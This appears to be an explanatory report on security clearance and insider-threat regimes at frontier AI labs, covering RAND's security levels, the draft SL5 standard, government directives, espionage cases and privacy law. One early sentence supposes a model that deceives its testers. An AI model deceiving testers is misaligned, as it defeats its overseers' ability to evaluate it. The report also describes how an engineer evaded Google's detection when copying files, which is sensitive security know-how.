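# Worker privacy and speech rights under security clearance and insider-threat regimes at AI labs

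## What is an insider-threat regime, and why would an AI lab want one?

An insider-threat regime is the set of rules and checks an organisation uses to guard against harm from people it trusts. It usually includes background investigations before they start, monitoring while they work, limits on outside contacts, and secrecy duties that can outlast the job. Governments built such regimes for intelligence officers, soldiers and weapons designers. Researchers and officials now propose extending them to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

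A lab relies on the same people to keep its models secure and to notice when those models are dangerous. An engineer who tests a new model before release has access to it, so she may be able to copy it and sell it. She is also among the first to see that the model helps users build a weapon, or that it deceives its testers. If she downloads the test results and then calls someone outside the company, the logs look much the same whether she has called a foreign intelligence officer or a regulator. Rules strict enough to keep her from calling the intelligence officer can also keep her from calling the regulator.

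### What an insider can take, break or reveal

An insider is an employee, contractor or other person with authorised access to a lab's systems or secrets. The most valuable thing an insider can reach is usually a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, showed that training a model costs far more than running it. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

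Insiders can do three kinds of harm. Theft means taking model weights or trade secrets for personal gain, for a competitor or for a foreign state. Sabotage means damaging or secretly altering a system, for instance by planting a backdoor that an enemy could use in wartime. Leaking means releasing information to outsiders without permission, whether for money or out of vanity, carelessness or conscience. Some releases that a company would call leaks are protected disclosures, which means the law forbids an employer to punish the person who makes them.

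RAND reported in 2024 that the weights of a leading model had leaked irretrievably at least once, and perhaps twice. Meta's LLaMA appeared on a public forum in March 2023, after the company had begun sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French lab Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. In both cases someone with legitimate access, or close to it, broke the company's trust, and neither case is evidence of espionage.

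Model weights fill terabytes of storage, so a lab can watch for large transfers, and most staff can do their work through an interface that never lets them copy the file. Know-how is harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a study of the techniques that improve AI systems, points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of them. This matters for employees because, while a lab can protect a file mostly by controlling computers, protecting know-how requires controlling what people say and to whom, even after they leave.

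### RAND's five security levels

The field's common scale for security comes from RAND's 2024 report. Each security level (SL) describes the attackers that a lab at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers a lab at this level should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber organisations |
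| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The scale first covers insider threats at SL3, so a lab that aims only for SL2 has not committed to guarding against its own staff. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is based on SL5, and it assumes an attacker with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public.

Such an attacker can also go through a lab's staff, which becomes easier than hacking as improved technical defences make breaking in from outside slow and expensive. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who also led the RAND study, lists human intelligence methods: bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, and putting pressure on the organisation itself. Nevo concludes that AI systems need protection from insiders and that staff need protection from people who would coerce them. An engineer whose parents live under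 a hostile government, for example, may be the victim of a crime long before she poses a threat to her employer.

RAND's immediate advice to labs was to give fewer people access to weights, set up insider-threat programmes and hire outsiders to simulate attacks. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research to rank what the field should do next. Its priority areas include personnel vetting, which means investigating a person's background, finances, contacts and conduct, but vetting was not among the ten scored as most important. A national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage ranked first. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

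### How strong is the evidence of a threat?

The strongest case comes from Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than two thousand pages about the chips and software Google uses to train its AI models. According to the indictment, he avoided detection by Google's automatic checks by pasting the material into a notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading them to a personal account. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China. Google found the main uploads only in December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

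That is a serious failure of internal security, but it differs from the scenario behind SL5 in two ways. Ding took designs for computing infrastructure, not model weights. The evidence at trial also mainly showed a man building his own company. Prosecutors did not have to show that a Chinese agent recruited him, because economic espionage requires only that the thief intend or know that a foreign government will benefit.

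North Korean operatives get into companies by taking remote jobs under stolen American identities, while accomplices in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them online. One accomplice, an Arizona woman sentenced in 2025 to more than eight years in prison, helped such workers get jobs at over 300 companies. The operatives usually aim to earn wages for the North Korean state, but the jobs also give them access to company systems. In 2024 KnowBe4, a security-training company in Florida, hired an engineer for its internal AI team after four video interviews and a background check, which found no problems because the identity belonged to a real person. The new hire's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived, and the company cut it off. In June 2025 US prosecutors said that the wider scheme had gained access to export-controlled files at a California defence contractor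 that develops AI-powered equipment. Neither company was a frontier lab, but both hired from the same remote labour market as frontier labs.

The most recent case happened at a frontier lab, OpenAI. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September 2026. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications. They say cameras showed him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. In a later filing, described in Focal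 News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), they said investigators had found dozens of recordings, some with AI-generated transcripts.

These are allegations, and no court has yet decided who planted the device. The public accounts also don't fully agree on the timing. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) dates the footage allegedly showing Alfozan planting a device to 5 October, several days after the discovery that the Justice Department describes. The motive is even less clear. According to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors wrote in October that he might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both. They point to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI venture, but that contact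 could be explained by either espionage or an ordinary job offer.

The complaint does not allege spying. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse said on 24 November, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The next day prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail, and the court set a hearing for 3 December.

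Some former staff were not surprised that such a thing could happen. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain the weights. The insiders whom a security regime would watch were also the people best placed to report the lab's vulnerability to spying.

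### How a US security clearance works

Most proposals for AI labs borrow from the US security clearance system, in which the government investigates a person before deciding whether they may have access to classified information.

1. A federal agency, or a contractor that the government has approved for classified work, sponsors the candidate for a post that needs the access. Nobody can apply alone.
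2. The candidate completes Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than a hundred pages. It covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use, arrests, parts of the person's mental-health history, and membership of groups that pursue terrorism or the violent overthrow of the government. Many of the questions go back seven or ten years, and a knowingly false answer is a crime.
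3. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, compare the answers with police, court, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance they also interview the candidate, along with colleagues, neighbours and other acquaintances.
4. An official called an adjudicator weighs the file against thirteen published guidelines, and the candidate can contest a refusal.
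5. The successful candidate signs a nondisclosure agreement, a contract not to reveal specified information. The duties in the government's standard version continue for life unless the government releases the person in writing.
6. Continuous vetting follows. Automated systems keep checking criminal, financial and other records, where investigators once reopened each file every five or ten years. Holders must also report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts themselves.

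Even then the clearance does not open every door. Under the rule of need-to-know, an approved person sees only what the job requires.

An insider-threat programme is an organised effort to prevent, detect and investigate harm done by insiders, and it adds monitoring of conduct at work. President Obama ordered federal agencies with classified networks to set up such programmes in 2011, after Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, had passed hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks. Each agency must name a senior official, monitor what users do on classified networks, train staff to recognise and report warning signs, and combine personnel, security and computer records for one team to review. In 2016 the Defense Department extended similar duties to contractors that hold classified information. Combining the records is important because it can reveal conflicts between them.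 A badge scan in California and a login from China are each unremarkable, but an analyst who sees both under Ding's name on the same day has a reason to ask questions.

### Government clearance, private imitation, company security

A lab might use a government clearance, a private system modeled on one, or ordinary company security. An employee could struggle to tell them apart day to day, but their authority comes from different sources.

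In a government clearance system, officials decide who gets access to classified information. A lab needs cleared staff to run a model on a classified military network, but it cannot obtain clearances merely to guard its own weights, which are company property and ordinarily unclassified. A company can imitate this system privately, using a long questionnaire, outside investigators, grades of access and lasting secrecy. However, it has no right to search intelligence files, and its main sanctions are dismissal and a lawsuit. Ordinary company security consists of badges, passwords, activity logs, a reference check and a standard nondisclosure agreement. It deals mostly with the company's systems and much less with the employee's life outside them.

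The US Constitution limits what government may do and generally leaves private employers alone. An engineer dismissed by a federal agency for publicly warning about a dangerous system can bring a First Amendment claim, and a court may weigh her interest in speaking against the agency's interest in running its operations. If a private lab dismisses her for the same words, she has no such claim and must rely on a statute, such as a whistleblower or labour law, or on a term in her contract. The Fourth Amendment's limit on unreasonable searches doesn't generally bind private employers either. No general rule requires a company to publish its criteria or hear an appeal, so an employee may have less recourse under a private version of the clearance system than under the original.

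California and the European Union are exceptions. California's supreme court applied the state constitution's right to privacy to private organisations in *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994), which matters because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. EU data-protection law binds private employers directly.

Courts can also treat a private employer's actions as government action. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug and alcohol tests by private railways because federal rules required some of the tests and strongly encouraged others. Employees could therefore challenge the tests on constitutional grounds, but the Court upheld them as reasonable. Similar reasoning could apply to AI labs. Nevo proposes that federal agencies design the screening for lab staff, perhaps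 with exemptions from employment law, and cites the nuclear industry as precedent, where private operators vet workers under federal rules. The more closely officials dictate what a lab must do to its employees, the stronger the case that constitutional limits apply.

Four interests of employees are at stake under any of these arrangements:

- Privacy, because vetting and monitoring expose finances, health, relationships and messages.
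- Freedom of association, because an employer or the state may treat a relative abroad, a friendship or a membership as a risk.
- Public speech, because secrecy duties can keep people who understand the technology out of the debate about it.
- The reporting of danger, because an engineer who cannot safely take evidence to anyone outside the lab may decide to keep it to herself.

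## What would the proposals require of employees, and what do labs already do?

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the fullest account of what a lab might ask of its staff. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, published version 0.1 in March 2026. The group wants frontier labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Adoption is voluntary. The full definitions of the tiers, the criteria for approving or rejecting people, and the monitoring techniques are not in the draft but in a separate SenL Framework Document.

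Current and former security leaders at the labs helped shape the draft. The acknowledgements list Dane Stuckey, chief information security officer (CISO) at OpenAI; Jason Clinton, deputy CISO at Anthropic; and Vijay Bolina, former CISO at Google DeepMind. The Task Force notes that they don't necessarily endorse everything in the document. Their help suggests that the labs' security staff take the plan seriously, but it doesn't commit any lab to adopting it.

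### Five sensitivity levels

A lab that followed the standard would give every job a sensitivity level (SenL), from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of model weights. It would review each job's level once a year and whenever the work changed significantly. Each level adds duties to those of the level below.

| Level | Vetting | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
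| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | "Private SF-86" form; rescreening every 18 months at SenL-1 | Standard nondisclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Same form | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Same form, plus verified interviews with the employee and with referees | Notice of travel; acknowledgement that some actions need a second person's approval |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4; rescreening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the job |

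Everyone, including recruiters and accountants who don't work with models, would fill in the "Private SF-86", which is based on the government's clearance form. The lab would check the answers against sources that a private company may lawfully use. The standard doesn't list the questions. If they closely follow the government form, a lab would collect personal facts about its employees that few private employers hold.

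Employees at the lowest level would be rescreened nearly as often as those at the highest. Someone at SenL-1 would be rescreened about twice in three years, and a weight custodian almost every year. The levels differ much more in how deeply the lab investigates employees and what it forbids them to do.

At SenL-3 the lab begins to regulate life outside work. The draft mentions only foreign contacts at SenL-3 and travel at SenL-4, but the government's reporting rules for cleared contractors can go further. FISWG, a working group of industrial security officers in Florida, lists what these contractors may have to report, depending on their level of access. Besides foreign travel and contacts, the list includes marriage, cohabitation, a foreign roommate, treatment for alcohol or drug use, and contact with the media. If a lab adopted the whole list, staff might have to tell it when they talked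 to journalists.

The SenL-5 restrictions on employees after they leave could mean anything from a reminder about secrecy to a ban on joining a competitor. California voids most noncompete agreements, so such a ban would probably be unenforceable there, though employees would still have a duty to protect trade secrets.

Monitoring also grows with each level. At SenL-1 and SenL-2 it consists of periodic criminal checks and account audits. At SenL-5 the lab would closely watch how custodians use the most restricted systems. A single insider-threat team would bring together information security, personnel security, physical security, lawyers and human resources, and it could suspend someone's access when "risk indicators" appeared. The standard builds on a list of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, and reprints guidance from NIST. According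 to the guidance, personnel records are valuable because disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes. But using those records could raise serious privacy concerns, so the guidance recommends involving lawyers and a privacy official. The risk for employees is that an engineer who spends months arguing with her manager about a failed safety test may look disgruntled in this sense.

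Some of the strictest rules would apply in "Red Zones", which would contain the computers that hold the weights and the network on which staff do AI research. These zones are normally windowless, shielded against radio signals and closed to wireless devices. Nobody could be there alone, and anyone below SenL-5 would need a continuous escort while the lab logged what they did. The Task Force describes SenL-5 as a level for weight custodians, but Red Zones could include research offices in San Francisco. If they did, a lab would have to escort many of its researchers all day or put far more people than its weight custodians through the top level of vetting.

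Other controls protect the weights without any questions about a person's life. The systems that hold the weights would have so little outgoing bandwidth that nobody could copy them out over the network, even if other defences failed. Two people would have to approve sensitive operations on a covered model, and at least one of them would need SenL-5. The Task Force writes that two-person approval is particularly important because private vetting is limited against sophisticated adversaries. That limit makes it harder to justify asking every accountant to complete a vetting questionnaire.

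The draft's section on access agreements has no exception for protected disclosures, though the Task Force could add one in a single sentence. The omission matters most at the higher levels, where an employee would sign several agreements and re-sign them at least once a year, and none of them would include a statement that she may still report a danger to a regulator.

### Private vetting or help from the government

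The Task Force has since changed its emphasis. A web edition of the standard, still numbered 0.1, was updated on 4 June 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*). In that edition, the SL5 Task Force's page *Personnel Screening* describes two ways to vet people with unescorted access to the weights. The first is a formal partnership in which government agencies use their existing powers to investigate staff and decide who is suitable. The second is the SenL system, which a lab could run alone. The Task Force thinks the partnership gives the strongest assurance but may need new legislation. The revised page no longer mentions the Private SF-86 and leaves that kind of detail to the Framework, so it is unclear whether every employee would still have to fill one in.

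The SL5 Task Force still hasn't settled whether private vetting is good enough for SL5, according to the *Open Questions* page of its web edition. It also hasn't settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, or whether labs could lawfully carry out the monitoring in California and Illinois. California restricts background reports and the use of personal data, and Illinois restricts the collection of biometric data such as fingerprints.

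Employees could gain or lose if labs partnered with the government on vetting. Officials would learn more about each person because they can search intelligence files. The partnership might also give employees the clearance system's published criteria and appeals, or it might subject them to government investigation without those protections.

The day after the web edition's update, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in defence and intelligence. Section 4(c) directs the Defense Department (which the memorandum calls the Department of War), the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) to partner with "willing" companies to protect the country's most advanced AI. The partnerships may include help with personnel vetting, along with shared threat intelligence, simulated attacks,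 joint research and better data-centre protection.

The memorandum doesn't say what help with vetting means. An agency could advise a lab on how to write its questionnaire, or it could run employees' names through intelligence databases and tell the lab whom to avoid. The word "willing" refers only to companies, and the memorandum doesn't require employees' consent. Its closing provisions state that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so an engineer who lost her job after an agency passed a warning to her employer would need to seek a remedy under another law.

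Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, describes the partnerships as voluntary. But the firm asks whether another part of the memorandum, a planned reserve of private AI experts, might become an expectation of doing business with the Pentagon. Vetting could become one too, since a lab that wants defence contracts has good reason to agree to it.

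Government work brings other duties of secrecy. According to Crowell, an executive order of 20 November 2026 requires federal contractors to tell the White House and the contracting agency about requests from Congress concerning their work with the executive branch. If officials decide that executive privilege protects certain communications, the contractor must withhold them. A lab that takes classified contracts to get its staff clearances would also come under the order.

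The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to form the partnerships. The memorandum doesn't require them to announce any, and it remains unclear whether one now covers vetting at a frontier lab. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the NSA was taking a key role in a related scheme, the government's voluntary programme for testing AI models, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. If agencies treat vetting the same way, employees may not find out that their employer has accepted the offer.

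The agenda by Gekker and colleagues is the best guide to what government-backed vetting might involve. They propose adapting clearance investigations for people who handle model weights, training data, unpublished techniques and other sensitive research. They write that these investigations examine a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, substance use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media, and can include a polygraph test. They concede that some of this wouldn't transfer to unclassified work in a private company. Their later list of what a lab's programme should examine omits mental health treatment and polygraphs, although they don't rule either out.

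They say the government could either extend formal clearances to AI researchers in sensitive posts or run only selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance. The narrower version seems easier to defend because it supplies the one kind of information a private investigator can't get and doesn't require an employee's therapy records. They also suggest updating checks periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly.

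This proposal ranked tenth in the agenda for cost-effectiveness, which weighs importance against the effort required and the work already under way. The scores reflect the informed opinions of 14 workshop participants and of seven more experts who rated how hard each idea would be to carry out. Nobody has tested whether enhanced checks would stop thefts from AI labs.

Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells simulated attacks, security assessments and audits to labs and governments. Two of the three co-founded the company and own shares in it. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for supervising AI agents. The paper's conflict-of-interest statement lists several recommendations that could bring Irregular business, including security standards and public-private partnerships, but not background checks. Independent reviewers saw the statement before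 judging the paper. A commercial motive therefore seems a weak objection to the background-check proposal.

A better reason for caution is that the agenda and the SL5 Standard involved some of the same people. Gil Gekker and Omer Nevo of Irregular, and Vijay Bolina, wrote parts of the agenda and are acknowledged in the Standard. The agenda's other senior author, Nevo, led the RAND study behind SL5. Both documents say labs need deeper vetting, but given this overlap, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to two independent ones.

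The agenda also neglects employees' interests. Its eight conditions for a successful programme include protecting the trade secrets that companies share with agencies, but none gives an employee the right to see the evidence against her, appeal a decision or report a danger. The paper does warn that heavy restrictions could slow research and put off talented recruits. It also suggests that governments could make market access or permission to deploy a model depend on meeting security levels. Under such a rule, labs and their staff could hardly refuse the vetting.

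### What Congress enacted

Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, points out that since ChatGPT appeared, Congress has passed most of its AI legislation through the annual defence bill. In the draft for the 2026 fiscal year, section 1627 set security requirements for AI systems to address insider threats and supply-chain risks, according to GovWin's guide for government contractors, *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 1621 would have created a public-private partnership to protect highly capable AI systems, an idea close to the one in NSPM-11.

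Section 1513 of the act that became law on 18 December 2025 covers the same subject as the draft's section 1627. It requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, and gives insider threats as an example of the workforce risks the framework must cover. The department must also weigh the costs of security requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

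Section 1513 does not itself order background checks. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that once the framework exists, the Pentagon must write it into its procurement rules and its certification scheme for defence contractors. Companies that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon would then have to comply. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so the requirements could affect staff at several frontier labs. The effect on staff would depend on what the Pentagon means by insider-threat security. It could require access logs and two-person approval, or questionnaires and reports on foreign friends.

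The act also contains section 6601, on AI security guidance, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* classifies as applying mainly to the government. Together, the provisions could bring some labs under federal vetting rules, but they don't put AI researchers in general under a clearance regime.

### The case for treating labs like defence programmes

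All of this is milder than what Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay he published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him from its safety research staff. Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to be able to do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027. He argued that whoever had them first would gain a decisive military advantage, and that China would steal the secrets needed to build them because the labs were protecting those secrets no better than an ordinary start-up would. He thought a lab that waited until its models were obviously dangerous would start too late, because secure buildings, hardware and habits take years to establish.

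Aschenbrenner proposed protecting AI as the United States protects its most secret weapons programmes. Researchers would hold security clearances and work in rooms built for classified material. They would face extreme vetting, regular integrity tests and constant monitoring. They would also know little about other projects and have much less freedom to leave. Aschenbrenner thought private companies couldn't manage this on their own and expected the government to take charge.

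His strongest point is about lead times. The SL5 Task Force relies on it too, and chose to begin with measures that a lab must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware. But the point supports an early start on a shielded data centre, which takes years to build, much better than it supports an early rule about second jobs. A lab can introduce such a rule in a week, so it can wait until it has better evidence that it needs one.

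Whether the remaining restrictions are justified depends on how long a stolen secret stays valuable. Lifelong monitoring is excessive if it only delays a rival who would discover the technique independently within a few months, but almost any restriction starts to look reasonable if the theft of one model could decide a war. Aschenbrenner's conclusions follow fairly naturally from his forecast, but a reader who doubts the forecast has little reason to accept the most severe ones.

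The limit on leaving is the most troubling part of his list for the employees it would cover. AI researchers currently have more bargaining power than most employees because other companies want to hire them. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and within days the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had dismissed. Employees who can't leave couldn't make such a threat, even if they objected to a dangerous project.

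### What labs already do

The labs began protecting their models and monitoring their staff before any standard or law required it. They have published much more about the protection than about the monitoring, so most of the detail on monitoring comes from the press.

In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), Anthropic recommended two-party control, in which nobody has permanent access to the most sensitive systems and employees must give a colleague a reason and get temporary permission to enter one. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said it was using more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to model weights and limits on how much data could leave the systems that hold the weights. OpenAI described a similar approach in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), in which several people must approve access to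 sensitive resources such as weights.

Shortly before its 2025 announcement, Anthropic changed its safety policy so that the new level of protection no longer had to withstand theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. These employees are the best placed to steal a model, so the change suggests that Anthropic did not then think it could promise to stop them.

OpenAI's appointments and job advertisements show a growing interest in staff as a source of risk. In June 2024 it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA until that February, to its board and its safety and security committee. That year it also advertised for an insider-risk investigator, whose duties would include analysing unusual activity inside the company. These facts show that OpenAI was building the kind of team the SL5 Standard describes two years before the draft standard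 came out, but they don't show how intrusively it investigates people.

The *Financial Times* reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI were among the technology companies that had tightened their screening of staff and recruits because of concern about Chinese espionage. In July 2025 it reported that OpenAI had gone further and adopted "tenting", which restricts knowledge of a project to people admitted to it. During work on the model that became o1, employees had to check that colleagues had been admitted to the project before discussing it in shared offices. OpenAI was also keeping some technology on computers with no outside connection, controlling access to certain rooms with fingerprint scans and blocking unapproved internet connections.

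Tenting is another name for need-to-know restrictions. It limits what any one spy can learn, but it also prevents conscientious employees outside the tent, such as safety researchers, from objecting to projects they don't know about. OpenAI doesn't seem to have applied the practice consistently, judging by what insiders told Reuters about its main code repository.

The technology publication The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI uses a special version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of leaks. When a news story about the company appears, security staff give the text to the system, which can search internal documents, Slack messages and emails. It then suggests which files or channels contained the published information and who had access to them.

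With such a tool, a company can search employees' messages after every news story. A human investigator would need days to read the messages of several hundred people and would probably do so only after a serious leak. The tool also produces a list of people who could have leaked the information, most of whom didn't. The search works the same way whether the story reveals a trade secret or a safety failure that the company would prefer to keep quiet.

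Meta confirmed in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to dismiss more. Its statement didn't distinguish between technical secrets and remarks made at staff meetings.

Some monitoring is introduced for reasons other than security. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had told the workers who train its Grok chatbot to install tracking software called Hubstaff, in some cases on their own computers. The software can record which websites and applications a person uses during working hours. xAI presented it as a way to understand and organise the work. The effect on workers' privacy is much the same as that of security monitoring, and a security team can later ask to see the records.

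Restrictions can also continue after employment, at least in Britain. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used noncompete agreements to keep some departing staff from working for a competitor for up to a year while still paying them. Such agreements slow the spread of know-how without requiring the company to monitor former staff. They also keep experienced researchers from working at other labs during a period in which the field may change completely.

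Labs already use much of what the SL5 Standard would require in the office, such as two-person approval, divided projects and monitoring of company systems. There is much less evidence that they have adopted the parts that cover employees' private lives. No frontier lab has publicly announced that all its staff must complete a form like the SF-86 or report their foreign friends.

The table sets the main measures beside the interests they affect.

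| Measure | Who proposes or uses it | Status | Interests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long personal disclosure form for all staff | *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Voluntary draft | Privacy |
| Reports of foreign contacts and travel | *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Draft for labs; already binding on cleared contractors | Privacy, association |
| Restrictions after leaving | *SL5 Standard for AI Security*; Aschenbrenner; Google DeepMind, according to the press | Draft; reportedly used in Britain | Freedom to change jobs, possibly public speech |
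| Background checks with government help | Gekker and colleagues | Proposal | Privacy, association |
| Partnerships that may include vetting | White House | Ordered in June 2026; unclear whether any lab receives help with vetting | Privacy, association |
| Pentagon security framework covering insider threats | Congress, in section 1513 | Law since December 2025; reaches contractors through procurement rules | Depends on the rules |
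| Two-person approval for access to weights | *SL5 Standard for AI Security*; Anthropic; OpenAI | In use, according to both companies | Little effect on private life |
| Projects closed to other staff | OpenAI, according to the press | Reportedly in use | Reporting of danger |
| AI searches of messages to trace leaks | OpenAI, according to the press | Reportedly in use | Privacy, public speech, reporting of danger |

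## How far may a lab look into its employees' lives?

Informational privacy is a person's interest in controlling what others learn about her. American law protects it mostly through statutes on particular practices, such as background reports and lie-detector tests, so what a lab may find out depends on the method it uses and who carries it out. European law has broader rules that cover nearly every method.

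An employee who fills out a disclosure form like the "Private SF-86" reveals a great deal, but she knows what she has disclosed. She knows much less about what her employer learns through continuous vetting. The US government had enrolled its whole national security workforce in continuous vetting by January 2025, according to the *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025). Monitoring at work can collect still more, including half-finished drafts, private jokes and searches for a doctor.

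Vetting and monitoring also gather information about people who haven't applied to work at the lab. The government's form requires the names, addresses and citizenship of parents, siblings and in-laws. An engineer can consent to disclosing her own debts, but not for her brother. When a lab reads her messages, it also reads what her friends wrote to her.

### What the Supreme Court decided about background checks

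The main US precedent, the Supreme Court's *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), involved scientists who worked for a private institution on government projects. NASA owns the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but Caltech runs it and employs the staff. In 2007 NASA changed its contract with Caltech to require everyone with long-term access to the laboratory to go through the standard background check for federal civil servants. Managers told staff that anyone who didn't complete it would lose access and probably their job. Twenty-eight employees sued. None held a sensitive post, many had worked there for decades, and one had helped design trajectories for the Apollo Moon landings.

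They accepted most of the questions but objected to two parts of the process. Form SF-85, a much shorter counterpart to the SF-86, asked about illegal drug use in the past year and any treatment or counselling for it. Another form asked landlords and referees whether they knew anything adverse about the employee's finances, drinking, "mental or emotional stability", general behaviour or "other matters". A federal appeals court thought the treatment question and the open-ended questions were probably unconstitutional.

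All eight justices who took part disagreed. Six assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects an interest in keeping personal matters private, and held that these checks would not violate it. The other two, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, would have ruled that no such right exists and left the subject to legislatures. *NASA v Nelson*, a commentary on TeachPrivacy's privacy-law blog, welcomed the ruling's narrowness because lower federal courts had developed the right much further than the Supreme Court had.

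The majority reasoned that the government has more freedom when it manages its own workforce than when it regulates the public, and that these were reasonable questions for an employer to ask. The questions didn't have to be necessary or the least intrusive available. The government also counted drug treatment in an employee's favour. The majority also relied on the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits the personal records a federal agency may keep and makes wilful disclosure of them a crime. Caltech did not receive the adverse findings.

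*Nelson* is a ruling on the Constitution, so it doesn't settle what a private lab may do on its own initiative. It would matter if the government vetted a lab's staff. An agency offering help under NSPM-11 could point out that Caltech's scientists were private employees too. Lawyers for the lab's staff could answer that the Court ruled on the SF-85, not on the far more intrusive SF-86.

A lab that asked the government's questions on its own would lack the safeguards the Court relied on. The Privacy Act doesn't apply to companies, and a lab that investigates its own staff learns everything the investigation turns up. Even when a federal agency holds the file, the act gives only US citizens and permanent residents the right to see and correct it. An engineer on a work visa, who is more likely than most to face questions about foreign influence, generally doesn't have that right.

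The Court's reasoning could also become circular. To show that background checks were ordinary, the majority cited a brief from the trade association of the companies that sell them, according to which more than 88 per cent of US companies run such checks. If most frontier labs adopted a private SF-86, a later court might find that form ordinary too.

### California's rules on background reports

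For a lab in San Francisco, the most important statute on vetting is California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA). It applies when an employer obtains a report from an outside agency on someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1786.16*, the employer must:

1. tell the person, in a document that contains nothing else, that it may obtain a report, for what purpose, from which agency, and what the investigation will cover;
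2. get her written authorisation;
3. offer her a box to tick if she wants a copy, and send it within three business days of receiving the report.

These duties don't apply when the employer seeks the report because it suspects the person of misconduct.

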